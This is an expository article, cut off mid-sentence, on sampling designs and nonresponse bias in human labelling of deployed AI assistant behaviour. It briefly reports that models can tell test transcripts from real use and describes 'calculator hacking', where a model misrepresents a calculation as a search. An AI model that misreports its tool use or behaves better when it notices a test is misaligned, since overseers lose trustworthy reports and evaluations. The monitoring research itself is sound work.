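# Sampling Designs for Human Labels of Deployed AI Behaviour, and Bias from Missing Responses

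## What is measured, who labels it, and how labels go missing

A public AI assistant writes far more than its makers can read. To estimate how often it behaves harmfully, the company that runs it (the operator) draws a sample of what the assistant has done and asks people to judge whether each item is harmful. Each judgement is called a label. Prevalence is the share of all items in which the harm occurs. Survey statisticians, epidemiologists and drug regulators have long used the same approach to estimate what they cannot count in full. It is difficult to apply to AI systems both because the harms that worry operators most often occur in fewer than one conversation in a thousand and because many of the labels operators request are never provided.

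The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats such work as part of post-deployment monitoring. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", and monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not. They cover the system and whatever interacts with it directly, but not effects on the wider economy. They gathered views from more than 250 workshop participants in 2025 and from 87 papers. The complaint most relevant to sampling is that ground truth is scarce after release, because trustworthy labels come late, are expensive or do not exist.

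### Why tests before release do not give the rate

Before release, developers test a model on prompts they have written or picked because they are hard. The failure rate on these prompts has no fixed relation to the rate in ordinary use, where hard prompts are a small part of the traffic.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the failure rates of four GPT-5 series models on a test and in production. On a set of real prompts on which earlier models had failed, GPT-5.1 produced disallowed sexual content 6.6% of the time. In production it did so in 53 of every 100,000 replies, or 0.053%. Its successor, GPT-5.2, did so less often on the test (3.9%) but more often in production (88.7 per 100,000). For extremist content, none of the four models failed on the test, but their production rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6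 per 100,000. Across 27 comparisons between successive models, the test correctly predicted the direction of change in production 16 times, counting its three ties on extremism as misses.

Models can also tell many tests from real use. The team showed transcripts to a separate instance of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary traffic. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, against 5.38% of real ones. So the transcripts contain cues that a model can detect, though this alone doesn't show that a model behaves better when it notices them. An operator who relies on the test figure has to assume that the model doesn't behave better in tests for this reason.

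To fix this, the team replayed real conversations. They removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and graded the result. This worked much better. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the method works only for behaviours that occur in at least 1 of 200,000 messages. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was 21 times too low, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents the action as a search. The method can produce good forecasts, but it needs logs from a system already in use, and only measurement after release can reveal an error that large.

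### What the logs leave out

Some use never enters the logs that an operator can study. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations but had to leave out users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, Temporary Chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and every conversation with a file attached. Their rates therefore describe only the remaining conversations. Rao and colleagues add that when a system runs across many separate components, operators struggle to assemble one complete record of what it did.

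Even a complete transcript omits much of what determines whether a conversation did harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The study mostly rated the *potential* for such harm, because a transcript seldom records a user's values or what the user did next. If the assistant writes a message for a user to send to their partner, the transcript is the same whether the user sends it and regrets it or deletes it. Occasionally users came back and said what had happened, including some who had sent such messages and later wrote "it wasn't me", but most conversations have no such follow-up.

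The operator can instead ask the user, who knows the circumstances around the conversation but may not recognise the harm in it. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm drew *more* thumbs-up ratings than average. A reviewer, meaning a person whom the operator pays or assigns to label behaviour they took no part in, sees only the conversation. Experts also disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated replies about mental health agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A model can also label behaviour, and GPT-5 produced the labels behind all the rates from Williams and colleagues.

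### One harm, several rates

Suppose an assistant holds one million conversations a day and confidently gives dangerous medical advice in 1,000 of them. The prevalence of this harm is 1 in 1,000 conversations, or 0.1%.

That figure changes with the unit. In a hypothetical week, two million people use the assistant and 7,000 conversations go wrong. Each conversation contains ten replies, and in those that go wrong, only one reply is harmful.

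| Unit | Units with the harm | All units | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply, in a day | 1,000 | 10 million | 0.01% |
| Conversation, in a day | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% |
| User in a week, if every harmful conversation has a different user | 7,000 | 2 million | 0.35% |
| User in a week, if each affected user has ten harmful conversations | 700 | 2 million | 0.035% |

The two rows for users differ tenfold, even though the assistant behaved equally badly in both. The gap is even wider for an agent, a system that carries out tasks through many small actions. If an agent takes 200 actions per task, one harmful action in every 1,000 tasks is a rate of 1 in 200,000 actions.

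In its post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicide, they are 0.15% and 0.05%, but the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages because one message is enough to count a user, and most of that user's other messages are about something else.

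All six numbers describe distress among users, though readers could easily mistake them for rates of misbehaviour by the model. Even a small percentage can represent many people. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people.

The right unit depends on the decision. Replies suit a comparison between two versions of a model, while users suit an estimate of how many people a harm reaches. A single reply can also be too little to judge, because warning signs may be spread over many messages or become clear only with time, as OpenAI notes in a post on recognising context in sensitive conversations. Published figures use different units. Williams and colleagues count replies, Sharma and colleagues count conversations, and converting one into the other requires knowing how long the conversations are and how the harm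 clusters within them.

### Samples, responses and the rule of three

In a probability sample, every unit has a known, non-zero chance of selection, called its inclusion probability. If the operator in the example picks 10,000 of the day's conversations at random, each has an inclusion probability of 1 in 100, and the sample will contain about ten harmful ones. The operator could also use unequal chances, taking every conversation that mentions medication and a random 1 in 1,000 of the rest, then counting each sampled conversation from the rest 1,000 times. Conversations rated through a feedback button are not a probability sample, because nobody knows the chance that a given user will press it.

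The response rate is the share of requested labels that people give. If a conversation has a 1 in 100 chance of being selected, and a 30% chance of being labelled once selected, it has a 3 in 1,000 chance of reaching the data. The operator sets the selection chance and knows it exactly, but nobody sets the chance of a label, which may differ between conversations that went well and those that went badly.

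Suppose that the labels do arrive and none of them reports the harm. If the prevalence is *p* and the draws are independent, the chance that *n* labels all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small clinical trials, sets out:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

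Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and the limit is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

With 3,000 clean labels, the limit is 1 in 1,000, which is the prevalence in the example. An operator who labels 3,000 random conversations in that example has a 5% chance of finding none of the day's 1,000 bad conversations. If the operator samples single replies instead, where the prevalence is 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding nothing in 3,000 rises to 74%, and lowering the limit to the true rate takes 30,000 clean labels.

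Drug safety has relied on the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. It also notes that regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule, not the rate of spontaneous reports, when they assign a frequency to a side effect that was found only after a drug went on sale. Presses of a feedback button are the AI counterpart of spontaneous reports, so the same caution applies to using their rate to estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

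The rule assumes that labellers recognise the harm when they see it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* addresses the same concern in drug trials by advising reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for adverse effects. The rule also assumes that missing responses carry no information about the harm. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary, which is much better evidence of safety if 99% of residents responded than if 10% did. If people who met the harm answer half as often as everyone else, 3,000 labels reporting no harm exclude only a prevalence above about 1 in 500.

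### Where a label is lost

If the operator keeps no log of a harmful conversation, that conversation has zero inclusion probability in any design that samples logs, however diligent the reviewers are. If a log exists and a reviewer opens it, the reviewer may still skip it because the transcript is in a language they read poorly, refers to a file they cannot open, is distressing, or is too ambiguous to label.

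A design that relies on users instead gives them a momentary prompt, a short question during or just after the interaction. The software may not show it, for instance because the operator limits how many prompts one person gets. The user may have already closed the app, or may see the prompt and dismiss it. One participant in the NIST workshops expected pop-up surveys to draw answers only from unhappy people, if from anyone. Other users are willing to answer but cannot judge the response. If the AI confidently states a wrong dose, for example, the user has no reason to suspect an error. The label is missing if that user skips the question and wrong if they answer that all was well, and a higher response rate does not correct wrong labels.

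These losses multiply. Suppose the operator selects 10,000 conversations for a prompt, the software shows 8,000 prompts, users answer 1,600, and 400 of those answers are "not sure". That leaves 1,200 usable labels, a response rate of 12%. If harm doesn't affect who answers, which is a generous assumption, about one of the ten or so harmful conversations in the sample would get a usable label.

### Three kinds of missingness

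Whether that assumption holds matters more than the response rate itself. A classification that goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin separates the possibilities.

Labels are *missing completely at random* when their absence is unrelated to the conversation or the user, as when a storage fault deletes a random tenth of them. This makes the sample smaller without biasing it.

Labels are confusingly called *missing at random* when their absence depends only on things the operator has recorded. Suppose that half of the million conversations take place on phones and contain 800 of the 1,000 harms, and that the assistant asks every user for a label. Phone users answer 10% of these prompts and desktop users answer 30%, whether or not they met the harm. The operator receives 50,000 labels from phones, 80 of them harmful, and 150,000 from desktops, 60 of them harmful. Pooling the labels gives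 140 harmful ones in 200,000, or 0.07%, which is too low. But the rate is 0.16% on phones and 0.04% on desktops, and averaging the two equally, because each device accounts for half of the conversations, gives the true rate of 0.1%.

Labels are *missing not at random* when their absence depends on the values they would have had, even after accounting for everything on record. For example, one user might read alarming advice and close the app before the prompt appears, while another, with the same phone, topic and conversation length, gets sound advice and labels it as sound. Nothing in the operator's records distinguishes the two, so reweighting of the kind above will not help. Bad advice can also be overrepresented, if anger makes users more likely to respond. The operator cannot tell from the collected labels which kind of missingness applies, because that would require knowing the missing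 ones.

Proposals for measuring harm in use differ mainly over whose labels to rely on, and therefore over which losses to accept. Some researchers think reviewers should label random samples of logs, where the operator controls the selection and most of the labelling. Others think users should rate what they have just seen, since they know things that logs don't contain. A third group would have a model label everything and people check part of its work, which removes the shortage of labels but introduces the model's errors. The three groups also disagree about how often and when to sample, which Rao and colleagues list among the field's open questions. They disagree too about why response rates fall over time, how far missing responses distort the measured rate of a rare harm, and whether anyone can correct the distortion afterwards.

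## First view: random samples of logged behaviour, labelled by reviewers

The argument for using reviewers is that the operator chooses the sample. It draws conversations at random from the log without asking users anything, so a conversation that made someone close the app in alarm is as likely to reach a reviewer as one that ended with thanks, and users who don't respond can't bias the estimate. Reviewers skip items too, but they work for the operator, which can pass a skipped transcript to a colleague who reads the language better. A reviewer who is a pharmacist can also recognise a wrong dose that the user took on trust. If the operator later changes its definition of dangerous advice, reviewers can relabel last month's sample, but the operator can't find out how last month's users would have answered under the new definition.

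Social media companies have measured harmful content this way for years. Facebook (2019) describes sampling content that people had seen, labelling it, and calculating what share should not have been on the site. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a similar procedure for YouTube, in which reviewers judge the videos watched in a sample of views.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six authors. They drew 600 conversations at random from a set of 20,000, and clinicians read them without seeing any automatic flags. Six conversations involved suicide or self-harm, and in all six Ash had pointed the user to crisis help. With no failures in 600, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.5% of conversations. But Ash had only six chances to fail, and six successes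 out of six are compatible with failure in up to 39% of the conversations where a user is at risk.

The team also had a model screen all 20,000 conversations, and clinicians read those that the model flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed. This search found three failures, all involving self-harm. If those were the only failures, a random sample of 600 conversations would include one less than one time in ten. A small random sample can be unbiased and still reveal little about a rare failure, which is why most of the statistical work in this field concerns unequal chances of selection.

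### How to spend 10,000 labels

In simple random sampling, every conversation has the same chance of selection. The resulting estimate is unbiased, which Analysis Group's *YouTube's VVR Methodology*, a statistician's assessment of YouTube's measure, explains as being correct on average, though any single estimate can miss because of the luck of the draw. The standard error describes the typical size of that miss. For 10,000 labels and a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, it is

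√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.001 × 0.999/10,000) ≈ 0.00032,

or 0.32 per 1,000. A typical sample gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.6 per 1,000. If the harm doubled from one day to the next, two such samples would fail to show a statistically significant rise more often than not.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the same number of labels. The operator divides the conversations into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of the day's million conversations, and these 10,000 include 800 of the day's 1,000 harmful conversations. Then 8% of the flagged conversations are harmful, compared with about 0.02% of the rest.

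Each label now has to count for the conversations it represents. The standard way to do this, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, divides every label by its inclusion probability:

estimated prevalence = (1/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ*/*πᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of conversations in the log, *yᵢ* is 1 if the reviewer labels conversation *i* harmful and 0 otherwise, *πᵢ* is its inclusion probability, and the sum runs over the sampled conversations. If the operator labels 5,000 from each group, a flagged conversation has a 1 in 2 chance of selection and counts twice, while any other has a 1 in 198 chance and counts 198 times. On average, reviewers will find 400 harmful conversations among the flagged ones and one among the rest, and 400 × 2 + 1 × 198 is about 1,000, the true number. The estimate is unbiased because each conversation counts once on average. An unflagged one, for example, enters one sample in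 198 and counts 198 times when it does. The estimate stays unbiased whatever chances the operator picks, as long as it knows them all and none is zero.

The choice does affect the standard error. If *W* is a group's share of all conversations, *p* is its prevalence and *n* is its number of labels, the squared standard error is the sum of *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the two groups.

| How the operator divides 10,000 labels | Labels on flagged conversations | Labels on the rest | Harmful conversations found, on average | Standard error, per 1,000 |
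|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 100 | about 9,900 | 10 | 0.32 |
| In proportion to where the harms are | 8,000 | 2,000 | 640 | 0.32 |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 401 | 0.20 |
| Best split | 1,616 | 8,384 | 131 | 0.17 |

The best split matches the precision of about 35,000 simple random labels. It puts only 16% of its labels on the flagged conversations, even though they hold 80% of the harm, because most of the uncertainty about the total lies in the unflagged group. Under the equal split, the unflagged group accounts for 96% of the squared standard error. Its 200 harms are estimated from about one harmful label, and finding two or none instead would move the overall estimate by 0.2 per 1,000.

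The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the rule for the best split in 1934. Each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). That standard deviation is 0.27 for flagged conversations and 0.014 for the rest, so a flagged conversation should have 19 times the chance of selection. There are 99 times as many unflagged conversations, so the best split is 99/19, or about 5.2, labelled unflagged conversations for every labelled flagged one.

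An operator who instead sends 80% of the labels to the flagged group, because 80% of the harm is there, finds 640 harmful conversations but learns no more about the prevalence than from a simple random sample. Only one in three such samples includes a harmful conversation among its 2,000 unflagged ones, and that conversation then counts 495 times in the estimate. Such a sample is excellent for collecting examples of the harm, which is a different purpose from estimating its prevalence.

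The savings depend on how well the classifier separates the groups, which the operator won't know in advance, but a wrong guess does limited damage. If the classifier deteriorates and its flags capture only 500 of the 1,000 harms, the 16% split still gives an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of 0.25. If the flags become completely random, the standard error rises to 0.34, barely worse than that of a simple random sample, whereas an equal split would give 0.44.

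*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) applies similar reasoning to dividing work between people and a model. Human reviews should go mainly to the groups where the model predicts human ratings badly, and unequal sampling saves the most when the quality of those predictions varies widely between groups.

### A separate chance for every conversation

Classifiers usually produce a score, which an operator can use to give each conversation its own inclusion probability. If the score *f* is a trustworthy probability of harm, the best inclusion probability is proportional to √(*f*(1 − *f*)), multiplied by the item's size where items differ in size. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which studies human review of administrative texts, derives this formula. It is Neyman's rule again, with each conversation as its own group. Because of the square root, when both risks are small,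 a conversation with 100 times the risk of another is only about ten times as likely to be included.

Scores are often wrong, however, and the conversations that matter most are harmful ones with a low score. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), a paper on database queries, mixes risk-weighted sampling with a fixed share of uniform sampling, so that every record keeps a minimum chance of selection. Without that minimum, the sample could miss a whole class of positives that the model scores low. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) proves that even scores set to mislead, with full knowledge of the right answers, could waste labels but could not bias the estimate, provided that every selection probability is known and above zero.

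That protection disappears if reviewers read the riskiest conversations first. In the example, they could read all 10,000 flagged conversations and count exactly 800 harms, but the other 990,000 would have no chance of selection, and reviewers could not tell from the labels that they had missed 200 harms. *Counting Under Disagreement* makes the general point that under a fixed reading order, no estimator of the unread total is unbiased by design, so the operator has to trust the model about everything nobody read.

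### Pinterest's daily sample

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. The system measures how much of the content shown to Pinterest users violates policy, and does not cover chatbot output. A model does most of the labelling and people check part of it, but the sampling design would work equally well with human labels.

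Pinterest estimates the share of *views* that went to violating content, so an item that a million people saw counts a million times as much as one that a single person saw. Each item receives a sampling weight

*w* = *C*ᵃ × (*s*ᵇ + *ε*)

in which *C* is the number of views that day and *s* is a risk score from the company's safety models. The exponents *a* and *b* control how strongly views and risk affect selection. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production, so doubling an item's views doubles its chance, and doubling its score very nearly does. The small constant *ε* keeps low-scoring items in the draw, and items without a score, such as new ones, get a stand-in like the day's median.

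In its simplest version the system makes *m* draws with replacement, which means that an item can come up more than once. The chance *q* that a given draw picks a given item is the item's weight divided by the sum of all weights. The Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator then divides by *q*, much as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides by the inclusion probability:

estimated prevalence = Σ (*CᵢYᵢ*/*qᵢ*) / Σ (*Cᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

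*Y* is 1 for a violating item and 0 otherwise. The numerator estimates the views of violating items and the denominator estimates all views. Both are multiplied by the number of draws, which cancels. Because the system also stores how each item's views divide by country, part of the site and other segments, one daily sample yields a separate estimate for each segment.

Unequal weights can make the estimate less precise. Pinterest tracks this loss with the effective sample size, a measure due to the statistician Leslie Kish. It equals (Σ*k*)²/Σ*k*², where *k* = *C*/*q* is the weight of a draw in the estimate. When all weights are equal, this is the number of draws. But if 100 labels have a weight of 1 and one label has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four, because that one label carries half of the total weight.

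To choose the settings for a new policy, the team first decides how small a change it needs to detect and roughly guesses the prevalence. These two numbers determine a minimum effective sample size. The team then runs the system for a few days with views alone (*b* = 0) and with views and risk (*b* = 1), and records the effective sample size, the number of violations found and the width of the confidence interval. Finally, it raises *b* only until the sample contains enough violations, keeping the effective sample size at or above the minimum.

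Dobi and colleagues simulated the effect of raising *b* by drawing samples of 10,000 from 300,000 artificial items, of which 0.5% were violating. Raising *b* from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. At *b* = 4, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at *b* = 1 because a few labels with very large weights determined every estimate. The team also degraded the risk scores while keeping everything else the same. The worst degradation widened the interval by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

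The effective sample size barely changed when the scores degraded, so an operator who watched it alone would have missed the problem. It can also understate a sample's precision. The best split of the 10,000 labels above has an effective size of about 8,550, although it estimates the harm as precisely as 35,000 simple random labels. The measure accounts for the precision lost to unequal weights but not for the precision gained by putting labels where they are most informative. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of violations in the sample.

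In production, adding risk scores multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the results.

Usually only one person reads each of an assistant's replies, so views drop out of the formula and only the risk score remains. An agent's operator might replace views with, for example, the money at stake in each task if it wants to know the share of money affected rather than the share of tasks.

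### Judging a conversation from outside

All of this guarantees that the estimate matches, on average, what reviewers would have said had they read the entire log. Reviewers may still misjudge the harm, because it can depend on a user's circumstances.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a user's circumstances affect the safety of an answer. They collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models and had professionals in the two fields write profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A judge then scored each answer for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a user with a given profile. For highly vulnerable users, the scores fell from about 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users of low vulnerability, they stayed the same or rose. In a second experiment, the team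 added to the questions the personal details that users said they would be likely to disclose, or that professionals considered most relevant. Neither addition fully closed the gap between the two scores. The judge was a language model whose scores the team did not formally validate against human ratings, and they warn against relying on the exact sizes of the differences. The direction is still plausible, because a reviewer who imagines an average user will miss advice that is dangerous only to some users.

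Outsiders also disagree with one another. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 124 crowd workers rated 200 written dialogues from the point of view of the person seeking advice. Differences between the dialogues accounted for an estimated 12% of the variation in individual ratings of how human the adviser seemed, and 30% for accuracy and satisfaction, the highest of the qualities rated. The rest came from differences among raters and noise. When ratings were averaged over about five raters, the dialogues' share ranged from 41% to 69%. Raters also tended to let one overall impression determine their scores on separate qualities. In these dialogues, though, one person recommended films to another, and reviewers probably agree more readily about whether a dose is ten times too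 high than about whether someone enjoyed a suggestion.

People who take part in a conversation may also judge it differently from reviewers. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) reports that a support chatbot called Carebot did well when human reviewers and models scored single replies, but the caregivers who used it rated it no higher overall than the alternative and more often found it too practical. The caregivers were judging whole conversations about their own problems, so the two sets of ratings differ in both who judged and what they judged.

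Defenders of reviewers can answer that reviewers' reliability depends largely on the kind of harm. A trained reviewer will judge better than most users, from the text alone, whether a dose exceeds the safe maximum for any adult. For harms that depend on the person, reviewers can rate the potential for harm, as Sharma and colleagues did, or the operator can show them the user's earlier conversations. Disagreement between reviewers calls for more labels per conversation. With the same total number of labels, using five reviewers per conversation would reduce the 10,000 conversations in the example to 2,000 and raise the standard error of a simple random sample from 0.32 to 0.71 per 1,000. Giving a second reading only to conversations that someone labels harmful and to a random part of the rest would take fewer labels. None of this helps with harm that leaves no trace in the log, so the operator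 has to ask the user about it.

### Conversations that nobody may read

Privacy already limits what reviewers can read, and showing them more of a user's history makes the privacy problem worse. Meta leaves private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct out of its prevalence figures, but the surfaces it does measure still account for more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram. Almost everything an assistant does takes place in private conversations, so the same rule would leave its operator with nearly nothing to sample.

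Operators usually sample only from users who have agreed to share their data. Stamatis and colleagues did so for Ash, and warn that these users may differ from others in their distress, trust or engagement. This weakens the claim that nonresponse cannot bias the sample, because the conversations of users who refuse to share their data have no chance of being sampled.

Suppose that users have withheld 400,000 of the million conversations and that the harm is twice as common in those, perhaps because people who ask about embarrassing symptoms are more careful about privacy. The 600,000 available conversations then contain 429 of the 1,000 harms, a rate of about 0.07%, compared with the true rate of 0.1%. Labelling more of the available conversations would make the operator's estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

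Still, the operator can account for excluded conversations more easily than for users who ignore a prompt. It knows how many conversations it has excluded and can publish that number beside the estimate. It may also know some facts about them, such as their length or the type of account, and can use these to reweight the available conversations.

### How people misjudge rare events

Someone who reads hundreds of harmless conversations in a row starts to expect the next one to be harmless too. Psychologists have observed in radiology and airport baggage screening that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the prevalence effect.

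Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Asking more students about each image slightly increased the share missed. Majority votes correct errors only when the typical voter is right more than half the time. For instance, if each of three people has a 40% chance of spotting a cancerous cell, a majority will spot it only 35% of the time.

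To find out what reduces the misses, the team ran a field experiment with 290 participants on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In every condition, 20% of the images to be labelled were cancerous. A third of the images each participant saw were feedback images, which had known answers and were mixed in with the rest. The platform told participants whether they had labelled these correctly. The team varied whether 20% or 50% of the feedback images were cancerous, and whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability. Each participant worked in only one of the four resulting conditions.

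With 20% feedback, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the others. With 50% feedback, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates closer together. In the 20% feedback condition, combining nine yes-or-no answers per image reduced misses to 28%.

The best result with 20% feedback came from statistically corrected probabilities. Participants had systematically understated the chance of cancer, so the team used the images with known answers to fit a curve that maps stated probabilities onto observed frequencies. Correcting only each individual's answers raised individual misses to around 60%. When the team then also corrected the average of nine people's answers, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

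This result may not carry over to harmful conversations, because the experiment used images and a prevalence of 20%, which is 200 times that of the harm in the example. Misses may well be more common at 0.1%, but this study can't establish the size of the effect. The remedies also reduce misses by adding false alarms, which makes the estimate less accurate at 0.1%. If reviewers miss half of all harmful conversations, the estimate falls to 0.5 per 1,000. If they catch 91% of them but wrongly label 3% of harmless conversations, a simple random sample of 10,000 will yield about 300 false alarms and nine real cases, and the estimate will be 31 per 1,000. Fitting the correction curve is also hard, since an operator would need about 100,000 random conversations with known answers to include 100 harmful ones.

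A second reading fixes much of the false-alarm problem with little extra work, because experts need to look again at only those 309 conversations. To address misses, Epping and colleagues recommend that an operator keep two sets of items with known answers. The operator uses one set, which matches the real prevalence, to measure reviewers' performance, and the other, which contains enough positives, to keep them alert.

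Risk-weighted sampling also helps. Under the best split, 1.3% of the conversations in the reviewers' queue are harmful, 13 times the share in the log. The operator should shuffle flagged and unflagged conversations together and hide the flags, as Stamatis and colleagues did with their clinicians. Reviewers who could see the flags might review the unflagged conversations less carefully, and each harmful one they miss there lowers the estimated total by 118.

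## Second view: asking users to rate what they have just seen

People who favour asking users argue that nobody else knows what a person needed, whether they believed the answer, and what happened next. Suppose someone tells the assistant about a stomach ache and it suggests rest. A reviewer who reads the conversation will find the advice reasonable. Only the user knows that the pain turned out to be appendicitis and that they lost a day before going to hospital.

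Users can also rate conversations that nobody else may read. If users have withheld 400,000 of the day's million conversations from reviewers, the operator can still ask those users for ratings. For example, when a company runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through another firm's cloud, such as Amazon's Bedrock, the software by default sends Anthropic no usage metrics, error reports or bug reports. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists the rating survey as an exception that stays on.

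The reason to ask users at once is that they forget. Much of the evidence comes from the experience sampling method, which psychologists at the University of Chicago began to use in 1975. They gave people pagers that beeped at random times, and short forms on which to note what they were doing, thinking and feeling. *Validity and Reliability of the Experience-Sampling Method* (Csikszentmihalyi and Larson, 1987) reports that people were idling, for instance staring out of the window, more than 5% of the time. Earlier studies of time use, which relied on diaries, did not record idling at all. For other activities, the two methods gave similar frequencies, with a correlation of 0.93. So asking at once probably matters most for events too minor to remember, such as a slightly wrong answer, and less for serious ones that few people forget, such as an answer that put them in hospital.

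Memory can also change without fading. In *HaTS*, which describes the surveys Google runs inside its products, Müller and Sedley (2014) warn that people reinterpret an experience afterwards and that what happens in the meantime affects their answers.

### Random moments, fixed intervals and defined events

Christensen, Barrett and colleagues (2003), in *A Practical Guide to Experience-Sampling Procedures*, distinguish three schedules for asking.

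The Chicago studies used random moments. In most early work of this kind, people received seven to ten signals a day for a week, each at a random time within its own block of the day. This schedule estimates the share of *time* people spend in some state. It suits states that last, such as a mood, but is a poor way to find a rare harm. Suppose 1,000 people each use the assistant for half an hour of a 16-hour day and get eight signals a day for a week. Of the 56,000 signals, about 1,750 will arrive while someone is using the assistant. If the harm takes up 0.1% of that time, fewer than two signals, on average, will coincide with it. Random moments also over-represent long conversations, because a signal is ten times as likely to arrive during a 40-minute conversation as during a four-minute one.

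With fixed intervals, people report on a regular schedule, such as every evening or every Sunday. Christensen and colleagues consider this the least burdensome schedule because people can plan around the reports. The even spacing also makes it easy to follow change over time, and researchers can use the reports to estimate what share of users are in a given state each week. But if the question covers everything since the last report, people have to rely on memory again.

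Under the remaining schedule, people report after a defined event. Christensen and colleagues recommend this for rare events, such as lying, because a random signal or a daily form would usually miss them. It only works if the event is noticed. Shevchenko and Reips (2025), in *Samply Stream API*, distinguish events that software can detect, such as a phone entering a shop, from those that only the person can detect, such as an urge to smoke. People who have to start the report themselves may forget, or may not want to admit what happened.

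Software can detect that a conversation has ended or that an AI agent has deleted a file, but not that the AI's advice was wrong. Operators therefore tend to pick a frequent event, such as a question or the end of a session, and ask for a rating after a random sample of these events. They could also ask more often after conversations that a classifier flags and weight the answers accordingly, as with reviewers, provided that unflagged conversations still have some chance of being selected.

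Shevchenko and Reips connected a phone app to the live news feeds of the BBC and Germany's *Tagesschau*. The first item to appear in each of three four-hour windows a day triggered a survey notification. A GPT-4 model had rewritten each item, and participants saw the original, a paraphrase or a version containing misinformation. The 108 participants, all psychology students, judged whether the items were correct for two weeks and completed 83% of the surveys.

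The average rating for correctness was 3.6 for original items and 2.6 for those with misinformation, but the standard deviation within each group was more than one point, so the ratings overlapped a good deal. People asked on the spot can tell false content from true on average, but a single rating is weak evidence about a single item. Ordinary users may be worse at this than the participants were, because each survey ended by revealing whether the item was false, which taught participants to be suspicious. The schedule also gave no chance of selection to any item that came second in its window. An operator who prompted only after each user's first conversation of the day would similarly miss all later conversations.

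### How products choose whom to ask

Google samples users instead of page views. As Müller and Sedley describe it, the company divides a product's users at random into groups, invites a different group each week, and waits 12 weeks before inviting anyone again. It can therefore invite at most about 8% of users in a week. Someone who visits once that week has a similar chance of being invited to someone who visits every hour, which is what an estimate about users requires. Google often aims for 400 or 1,000 answers, which give margins of error of about 5 and 3 percentage points. That is enough to track satisfaction, but 1,000 answers would include only three or four cases of a harm that reaches 0.35% of users in a week.

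Kapa, whose software answers questions on other companies' websites, samples by question instead. According to Kapa's *User satisfaction*, each question has a 4% chance of bringing up a survey, after which the user gets no further survey for 30 days. Questions therefore don't all have the same chance of bringing up a survey, since those asked during the 30 days have none.

Take a user who steadily asks *k* questions every 30 days. While the user is eligible, it takes 1/0.04 = 25 questions on average to bring up a survey. The next *k* questions then have no chance at all. In the long run there is one survey for every 25 + *k* questions, so

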